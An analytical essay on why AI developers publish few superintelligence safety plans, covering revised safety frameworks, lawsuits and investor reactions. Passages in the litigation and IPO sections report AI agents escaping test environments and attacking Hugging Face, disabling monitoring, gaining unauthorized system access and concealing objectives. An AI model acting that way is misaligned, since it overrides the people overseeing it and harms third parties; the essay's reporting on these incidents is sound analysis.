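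The risk of embarrassment over a broken public promise discourages developers from promising what they can't deliver. But if that risk also helps safety staff win arguments inside the company, a developer that takes safety seriously has a reason to publish commitments it can meet.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics reply that Anthropic's promise was never a commitment, because the company could revise it at will. thezvi argues that the company now has only statements of intent and should stop using the word "committed". Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still face consequences.

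The critics also say that people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, acknowledged that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. But he questioned the point about regulation, because he saw the voluntary commitments as a way to make similar rules more likely to become law.

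Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who acted on it, and Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. The critics still have the better argument, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing has serious downsides, and Anthropic withdrew this one largely because it expected such downsides.

Critics in the press and among people who follow AI safety closely probably punished Anthropic more than they would have if it had stayed silent. thezvi reports that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. One reader of his post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

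Critics compared Anthropic with its own earlier promises, but FLI's graders compared it with its competitors, and a few months after the rewrite they gave it the joint-highest mark for existential safety. Several companies with no public strategy got an F. A company that cares mostly about how it compares with competitors has little to gain from not publishing a plan.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made its best-known promise about superintelligence in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

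Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%.

The 20% promise was hard to check. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year or a total that it could deliver mostly at the end. Outsiders could not see how the company divided its computing power, and they learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked. A specific promise creates accountability only if someone independent can measure whether the company has kept it. Still, the number made the story much more damaging once the shortfall came out, and a developer that had promised its safety team nothing specific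 could not have faced the same story.

### Softer wording at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's promise to pause weakened more gradually. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In version 2 (February 2025), it wrote that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" a hold.

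Version 3, in September 2025, made other parts of the framework harder to check. DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Zhu notes that DeepMind dropped the number and the dates, leaving only substantial acceleration "from historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. DeepMind also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and let comparisons with competitors' risks inform its deployment decisions.

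In version 3.1, from April 2026, DeepMind instead strengthened ten of the 16 existing commitments it materially changed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also criticizes DeepMind's practice, noting that the company took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model in 2025 and that its first attempt had little detail.

Meta changed its promises more openly. Under its 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" risk level. In the April 2026 version, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". For models at the "high" level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta stated this plainly in its changelog.

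The second change is smaller than it sounds, because Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk under the old framework. Under the new one, it can deploy such a model externally only with strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to that level. The first change is more serious for superintelligence, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company.

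In March 2025 Meta had also changed the text of its framework but kept the version number, 1.1, so two people who downloaded it a few weeks apart could have read different commitments. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and the replacement left out those that only matched them.

### How often companies announce what they change

Zhu studied how common such unannounced changes are. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and, for the seven developers that had revised theirs, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced each commitment from the old version to the new and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold, the strength of the promise or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn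 that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account, such as a changelog or blog post. These accounts covered 392 material changes as follows:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
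| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

The last two rows count as silent under Zhu's strict standard, so the rate is 64%. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. In one of them, xAI removed a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test and adopted a general criterion for acceptable risk instead.

Companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 material changes (75%) they made to their frameworks, not counting newly added commitments. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of this gap comes from changes they mentioned only vaguely (37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings), since the shares they did not mention at all were similar (33% and 30%).

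The exact figures depend on many judgment calls. Zhu counts a change as a weakening if it weakens a commitment in one way and strengthens it in another, but excluding these changes lowers the overall share only to 70%. Grouping changes by section of the document reduces the strict silence rate from 64% to 49%. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the initial coding and did all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study measures what readers could learn, not what companies intended to hide.

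Anthropic has the most transparent method of disclosing revisions, but also one of the clearest lapses. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for version 3, the largest. The announcement of version 3 discussed the loss of the pause at length but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes that Zhu found. For example, it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document.

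These results weaken the case for complete silence. Publishing promises is less risky for a company that can revise them quietly, because critics cannot punish a change they do not notice. If a developer only wanted to avoid accountability, a vague plan with a vague changelog would serve it nearly as well as publishing nothing, and would also earn it some credit for having a plan.

### Trading firm promises for openness

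If fear of breaking a promise discourages companies from publishing their plans, they should publish more when they are free to revise their goals. Anthropic did publish more about its plans and risks after its goals became non-binding. Karnofsky similarly expects Risk Reports to be easier to write honestly when an unwelcome conclusion does not force the company to stop.

The timing does not clearly support this, because new laws were also pushing companies to disclose more. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain broadly the same information companies must now give regulators. Anthropic might have written some of this material anyway, though perhaps not for the public.

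Judging by the RSP's history, fear of accountability helps explain why developers avoid firm promises about what they will do with far more capable systems. It is a much weaker explanation for publishing no plan at all, because Anthropic published goals, labelled them as revisable and later retired one, its alignment goal, in October 2026. Any other developer could publish a superintelligence safety plan on the same terms. The backlash in February might deter some of them, but much of the anger was about Anthropic presenting a revisable promise as a firm one, which a clear label would avoid.

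It is less clear whether the public gained from the trade. Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but warmed to it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company will not keep. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable and still justify releasing the model, and Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would. Openness can replace a firm promise only if regulators, customers or employees act on what they read.

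In November 2026, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic paused releases and training, which complicates the critics' case. In his response to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to know whether this pause will last long enough to meet his test, and outsiders can no longer judge its timing against the old policy's thresholds.

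## Fear that a published plan will be used in court

If a company drops a safeguard it published and its AI then hurts someone, lawyers for the victim could use the plan in court as evidence of what the company knew and had promised. The company's own lawyers might expect this and advise against publishing.

The worry is mainly about US courts, where each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and juries can award punitive damages. Rules vary by state, but the main types of claim are similar.

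### One plan, four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer publishes a plan that estimates a 5% chance of losing control of its next system. As a safeguard, the plan says staff will watch the system around the clock and cut it off from the internet if it misbehaves. Six months later the developer drops the night shift to save money but leaves the plan on its website. One night the system escapes and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

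The patient's family would probably start by claiming negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty to take reasonable care, and that its failure to do so caused the death. They would also have to show that the escape was reasonably foreseeable, which the 5% estimate would make much easier.

A published plan would also help plaintiffs argue that the developer should have kept the night shift. Under one test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose the night shift costs $20 million, dropping it raises the chance of an escape from 5% to 6%, and an escape would do $10 billion of damage. Dropping the shift saves $20 million but adds $100 million of expected harm, so the developer would be negligent under this test.

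*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, acknowledges that scholars dispute this test. Developers might reply that AI's benefits are large enough to outweigh even large risks. The paper warns against letting them claim that they can predict the benefits accurately but cannot predict the harms at all. A developer that had published an estimate of the harm would struggle to make that claim.

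The family might also ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. These require more than carelessness. In California, for example, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The estimate would show that the developer knew about the danger, and an email about the cost of the night shift could show that the developer went ahead anyway.

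Another claim is negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on the job of protecting others may have to do it carefully, even if they had no duty to take it on. For instance, a railroad that chooses to station a watchman at a crossing can be liable if it removes him without warning and a train hits a driver who had come to rely on him. The family could argue that the hospital relied on the promised monitoring and took fewer precautions of its own. Their argument would be weaker if the developer had only promised a night shift and never run one, since courts are more reluctant to find an undertaking in words alone. This claim should worry a company's lawyers for a different reason from the others, because the plan helps to create the duty, whereas in a negligence claim it is evidence about a duty the developer already has.

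Finally, a customer or a state could sue for deception under consumer protection law, even if nobody had died. Florida's law covers any "representation, omission, or practice that is likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer. The plan was accurate when the developer published it but became misleading once the night shift ended. Courts often dismiss vague claims, such as "safety is our priority", as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. They are less likely to dismiss a claim that staff watch the system around the clock, because it can be proved true or false. Companies that do publish therefore have a reason to be vague. Securities law and newer AI transparency laws also penalize misleading statements.

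### How jurors treat companies that weigh risk against cost

Jurors may think worse of a company because it studied a risk carefully. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service, focusing on companies that consider a safety improvement and decide it is not worth the cost. The paper begins with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The jury did so partly because General Motors had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

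Each participant considered a car accident. The versions differed in whether the company had analyzed the risk beforehand and in what kind of analysis it had done. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely.

They also penalized companies more heavily for placing a higher value on human life. This is perverse, because a company that values a life at $3 million will pay for safety measures that a company using $1 million would reject. *Corporate Risk Analysis* explains the result by anchoring, people's tendency to start from whatever number is in front of them. A juror who sees the $3 million figure may start from it when choosing a penalty.

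In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the amount depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. The mock jurors were also unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors than jurors and were less likely to expect zero risk.

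MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* says the experiments' main finding should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto. By his account, Ford left an eleven-dollar safety alteration out of the car because of a benefit-cost analysis. Other critics question how well mock trials predict real ones, in which jurors hear from both sides at length and judges can reduce the award. However, group discussion does not seem to restrain jurors. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book covering about twenty such experiments, in which awards became larger and more variable when jurors deliberated together.

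This research may help explain why FLI found no numerical bounds on the chance of failure at any of the nine companies. A developer that publishes a 5% chance of failure and keeps building looks a lot like a carmaker that calculated the risk of a fire and left the design alone. The comparison is imperfect because the carmaker also put a price on lives, which the developer would not have done. The anchoring result also concerned dollar values, so it is unclear whether a probability would have the same effect. But jurors' errors were especially large for accidents that were unlikely and very damaging, which is how most developers would describe loss of control. A lawyer could reasonably cite this evidence in advising against publishing a number, though nobody has tested whether jurors would react the same way to an AI company.

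### What plaintiffs do with published safety statements

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the suit that most resembles the imagined case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, compares dated versions of OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, now called the Model Spec. It alleges that OpenAI originally told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told it to stay in the conversation instead, and in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

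OpenAI had published these guidelines, so the lawyers did not need its internal records to argue that it had knowingly removed a safeguard. In a *News Alert* (2025), they said that because of the documents, they had changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That could raise the damages, according to Ostrovsky (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer told reporters the company had argued that Adam broke its terms of use.

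A plaintiff's lawyer could compare dated versions of a superintelligence safety plan. A company that revised its plan without announcing the change might look worse in court than one that explained the change.

State attorneys general have gone further and used OpenAI's statements about its long-term intentions. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and Altman, quotes *How we think about safety and alignment*, the same web page that OpenAI gave FLI as its published plan. Florida treats the page as marketing. It alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers, partly by presenting safety as core to its mission while knowing that ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information.

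Florida also cites OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and alleges that the team received only 1–2%. It says OpenAI spent a single week evaluating GPT-4o, although the company's own Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" as evidence that he knew about the dangers. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), unfounded claims of safety are the main charge in these suits too, and the suits cite the unfulfilled pledge of computing power as part of an alleged "façade of safety".

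California's November 2026 suit is the closest to a case about loss of control. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", noting that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

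California is using OpenAI's own safety research against it in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents could disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

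These suits make the fear of litigation more believable, since plaintiffs have already used warnings to argue that a harm was foreseeable and promises to argue that a company deceived people. But most of the suits began with something that had already gone wrong, and publishing nothing would not have prevented it. The plaintiffs also rely heavily on leaks and press reports. For example, Florida took its figure for the Superalignment team's computing power from an article in The New Yorker.

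### What courts have decided so far

The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve cases over psychological harm from ChatGPT proceed together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault in any of them.

In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while related cases continued in state court. According to the Daily Journal, he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which could differ between a user who harms himself and one who harms others. This suggests that a detailed account of known risks could matter more than a general warning, though it does not decide whether a published safety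 document can make a developer liable.

OpenAI made a related argument in September, when it asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A published statement that some users might turn violent would not prove that OpenAI knew what this user planned. Likewise, a developer's estimate of a 5% chance of losing control would show that it knew about a type of danger, but a court might still want evidence that the developer could have foreseen the particular accident.

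Florida's complaint comes close to an undertaking claim by alleging that OpenAI's duties of care "were assumed voluntarily". But Florida alleges that OpenAI assumed them by selling ChatGPT in the state, so a court could accept the claim without deciding whether a published plan creates a duty. The theory that it does is still mostly an argument made by lawyers.

### Why a private plan is not safe either

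A company that worries about lawsuits could write a plan and keep it private. This would protect the company fairly well against claims of deception and undertaking, because the public cannot rely on a document it has never seen or be misled by it. Secrecy would give less protection against negligence claims and punitive damages, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other before a trial, including drafts and emails, in a process called discovery. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, notes that plaintiffs in product liability cases have long been able to use a company's safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew.

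OpenAI has had writing much more personal than a safety plan used in court. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, its president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. A month later, Florida quoted the diary in its own complaint.

Companies can protect some documents through attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and a company would struggle to argue that a plan its engineers use every day is legal advice. The only sure way to keep an estimate out of court is not to write it down, so fear of lawsuits could explain why a company has no written plan as well as why it does not publish one.

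The best evidence that companies behave this way comes from cybersecurity. After a breach, an insurer typically sends in lawyers, who then hire experts to investigate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. As a result, companies bury findings that could have helped prevent further incidents "to avoid creating evidence of negligence". Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and see no reason why AI would be different. They want governments to change liability and discovery rules so that companies no longer gain by hiding or destroying what they learn.

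Trout and colleagues support this explanation only indirectly. They mention the problem briefly, rely on earlier research, and are writing about investigations after an incident, when a lawsuit may be weeks away. For a company planning for superintelligence, the threat of a lawsuit is more distant. The company also has a stronger reason to write its plans down, because it cannot run a large safety program without telling its staff what to do.

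California alleges something similar at OpenAI. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack, as well as an independent report it commissioned. If both accounts are roughly right, fear of legal consequences has limited what OpenAI discloses but has not stopped it from publishing some very unflattering facts.

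### The legal risk of having no plan

A company that avoids writing a plan lets plaintiffs argue instead that any careful developer would have had one. The company might reply that none of its rivals has a full plan either, but common practice is not always a defense. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tugboats carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. *Operational Agency* applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a developer with access to safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

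A missing plan could look particularly bad because the leaders of several AI companies have publicly discussed catastrophe. Plaintiffs can already quote Altman on the end of the world. An estimate of the risk would show more precisely what he knew, but his awareness of the danger is already public. A jury might well think worse of a company that warned of disaster without making a plan than of one whose plan fell short. Silence can also be deceptive if a company omits something consumers needed to know, which Florida accuses OpenAI of doing.

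Good documentation can help the defense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers could answer a charge of recklessness by showing that they followed professional standards, voluntary ethics guides and expert advice. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about insurance claims. An insurer can use test results and incident plans to compare what a company did with what it said it would do, which helps a company that kept its word. In the imagined case, records showing that the night shift was still running when the system escaped would be some of the developer's best evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

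Viscusi's experiments give reason to doubt that this always works, because even a sound analysis did not protect the company from mock jurors. But the companies in his experiments had studied a safety measure and rejected it. A record of safeguards that a developer adopted and kept should look better to jurors than an analysis of why it went without them.

Fear of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A published plan changes the expected cost of lawsuits mostly through smaller accidents that the company survives, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A lawyer who advises against publishing is mainly protecting the company from suits over failures much milder than the ones the plan is meant to prevent.

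That advice would apply to some parts of a plan much more than others. A numerical estimate of failure is risky to publish even if the company keeps all its promises, because a plaintiff can use it to prove that the company knew of the danger. A halting rule creates legal risk mainly if the company breaks it. Naming the executive who can order a halt adds very little risk, since a plaintiff would learn the name in discovery anyway.

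No developer has given FLI legal risk as its reason for not publishing. Z.ai, the only company that explained its choice in words, cited uncertainty about the solutions. But a company that feared lawsuits would have a good reason not to say so in writing.

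## What a plan tells investors and recruits

AI developers depend on investors to pay for computing power and on a fairly small number of researchers who know how to build and control advanced models. Both groups would study a superintelligence safety plan for clues about the company. A developer might not publish a plan because of what it expects them to conclude, even if its lawyers have no objection.

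Economists call something a signal if people use it to judge a quality they cannot observe directly. Signals are more convincing when they are hard to fake. Any company can say that it cares about safety, so investors and recruits learn little from the claim. They learn more when a company delays a profitable product for six months, because a company that did not care would be unlikely to give up the revenue.

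Investors and potential recruits can both read a published safety plan. Suppose a developer promises to stop training if it can no longer tell whether its newest model has hidden aims. A researcher who worries about loss of control might decide that the developer is serious and apply for a job there, while an investor might worry that the developer could cut off its growth at any time.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first.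 Anthropic released updated models that addressed complaints about cost and a model that refused requests too readily.

### Why investors might dislike a plan

In a serious plan, a company would admit that its product could cause a catastrophe, commit money to safety work that may never earn a return, and allow for a halt to development. Investors who have not already taken these things into account may decide that the company is worth less than they thought.

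A hypothetical company will be worth $1,000 billion unless a disaster destroys it. Its plan requires $20 billion of safety spending and has a 25% chance of leading to a halt that costs $100 billion, so the plan's expected cost is $45 billion, which leaves $955 billion. Under the plan, the chance of a disaster is 5%. An investor who believes these figures will value the company at 95% of $955 billion, or about $907 billion.

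Publishing the plan could raise or lower the company's valuation. An investor who had assumed a 2% chance of disaster and no halts would have valued the company at $980 billion, and the plan would reduce that by $73 billion. An investor who had assumed a 10% chance would have valued it at $900 billion, and would pay slightly more after reading the plan. The argument for silence therefore holds only if investors think the danger is smaller than the company does.

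Investors' reaction to a plan also depends on the kind of disaster they have in mind. If AI killed everyone, every other investment would be lost too, so investors can't protect their savings by moving them from an AI company to a supermarket chain. Admitting to a risk of extinction may therefore have surprisingly little effect on a developer's share price. A smaller disaster, such as an escaped model that damages a bank's computers, would hurt the developer far more than the rest of the market. A halt would hurt the developer and help its competitors, so of the three things a plan contains, investors have the most reason to dislike the promise to stop.

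Some investors should want that promise anyway. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that in October 2026 he urged Anthropic to pause its offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* adds that he wanted a full and transparent response to the concerns Anthropic itself had raised. It also reports that the city's stake in the company was worth less than $10 million.

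The funds held $330 billion in total, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). An AI catastrophe that took 1% off the value of their holdings would cost them $3.3 billion, more than 300 times their stake in Anthropic. Such an investor loses very little if Anthropic slows down and a great deal if it causes widespread damage. Levine's stated worry was narrower, that a catastrophic accident after the listing could hit Anthropic's share price. He is also an elected official, so he may have had political reasons to write. But he asked for more disclosure about safety, the opposite of what the investor argument predicts.

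The day before Levine's letter became public, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-level access to assess the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not pause after the letter, and ten days later it filed to sell shares.

### Why a prospectus has many warnings and few promises

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business for potential buyers and must include risk factors, which are warnings about what could make the investment go badly.

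The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained an important falsehood, or left out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier has already dropped its night shift when it says in its prospectus that staff watch its systems around the clock. It sells 980 million shares at $83 each, as Anthropic did. A system then escapes one night and the share price falls to $60. The buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total. The developer would owe less if it proved that something else caused part of the fall.

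A company that makes a promise about the future and sincerely means to keep it has not said anything false. Congress gave such statements extra protection in 1995 by creating a legal safe harbor. Under this rule, investors generally cannot win a private suit over a forecast or plan if the company accompanied it with meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the company knew it was false.

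Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, from this protection. A developer that described its superintelligence safety plan in its IPO prospectus would therefore not be covered. The developer would still have some protection, because judges have long held that specific warnings can keep a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. But a court would have to agree that the warnings were specific enough.

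The law treats warnings more favorably than promises, since a company that has warned of a danger is harder to sue when the danger materializes. No securities rule specifically requires a superintelligence safety plan, so omitting one does not by itself break the law. Lawyers drafting a prospectus therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of and promise very little about preventing them.

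The warnings do have to be up to date. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived part of a suit alleging that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned that privacy failures might happen when it already knew of one. The ruling gives companies a reason to disclose failures that have already occurred.

Securities rules also limit what companies can publish while preparing an offering, by restricting statements that could stir up interest in the shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it gave few details and stressed that the notice was not an offer to sell securities. Despite these rules, both Anthropic and OpenAI kept talking about danger. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, describes both chief executives warning about their own models in essays, social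 media posts and speeches to the United Nations.

Securities law probably discouraged Anthropic from putting firm commitments in its prospectus, but it is a poor general explanation for why developers don't publish plans. Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for many years and can use the safe harbor, yet neither has published a full plan. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it too can use the safe harbor for a new plan. The safe harbor would not protect it from consumer protection suits like Florida's, or from suits over false statements about what it is already doing.

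### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its filing public on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They took up 80 pages in an early draft that Reuters saw in September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the final section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

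The length of a filing's risk section means little by itself. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mills' comparison also includes a filing with 50,400 words of risk factors from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products are not expected to escape human control.

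The filing's content is more unusual. Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It admitted that its existing safeguards "are incomplete, may be outdated in light of evolving threat models" and that some people have already gotten around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

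Several of the warnings concern problems that a superintelligence safety plan would have to solve. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

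Anthropic does not hide the danger from its investors, but it tells them much less about what it would do in response. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible. In his reading, its core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

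Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In the main sentence, Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators and others, but does not say whether it shares them. Some of its staff are more direct. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk.

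There are good reasons for the difference. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and a company may have no agreed estimate to report. But Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). So at least one developer takes seriously the possibility that its own words will be used in court.

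Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that a prospectus covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to the company. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. Among other things, it would identify the people who supervise the AI and explain whether they can actually overrule it. A superintelligence safety plan would need to cover the same topics.

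### What the share sale showed

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on November 19, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest IPO ever. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

The sale shows that investors will put a lot of money into a company that warns them its technology could end humanity. The warnings may still have lowered the price. Bankers had suggested a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, but the $83 price implied about $1.5 trillion. Investors may have discounted the shares for risk or for another reason, such as customers switching to cheaper models. Mowshowitz notes that revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter. The first-day rise is not very informative, because banks usually price new shares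 a little low. In Ritter's long-run data, the average US offering gains a little under 20% on its first day.

More importantly, warning of a danger is different from planning to prevent it. Investors had accepted an admission of risk, which should do little to deter them if the worst outcome would wipe out all their other investments too. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had not asked them to accept a promise to stop even if its competitors continued.

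Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models and delaying its next training run. This is probably the closest we have to a direct test of how investors react when an AI company slows down. The shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the listing, but by December 4, four days after the announcement, they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune. If investors punished any delay, the price should have fallen.

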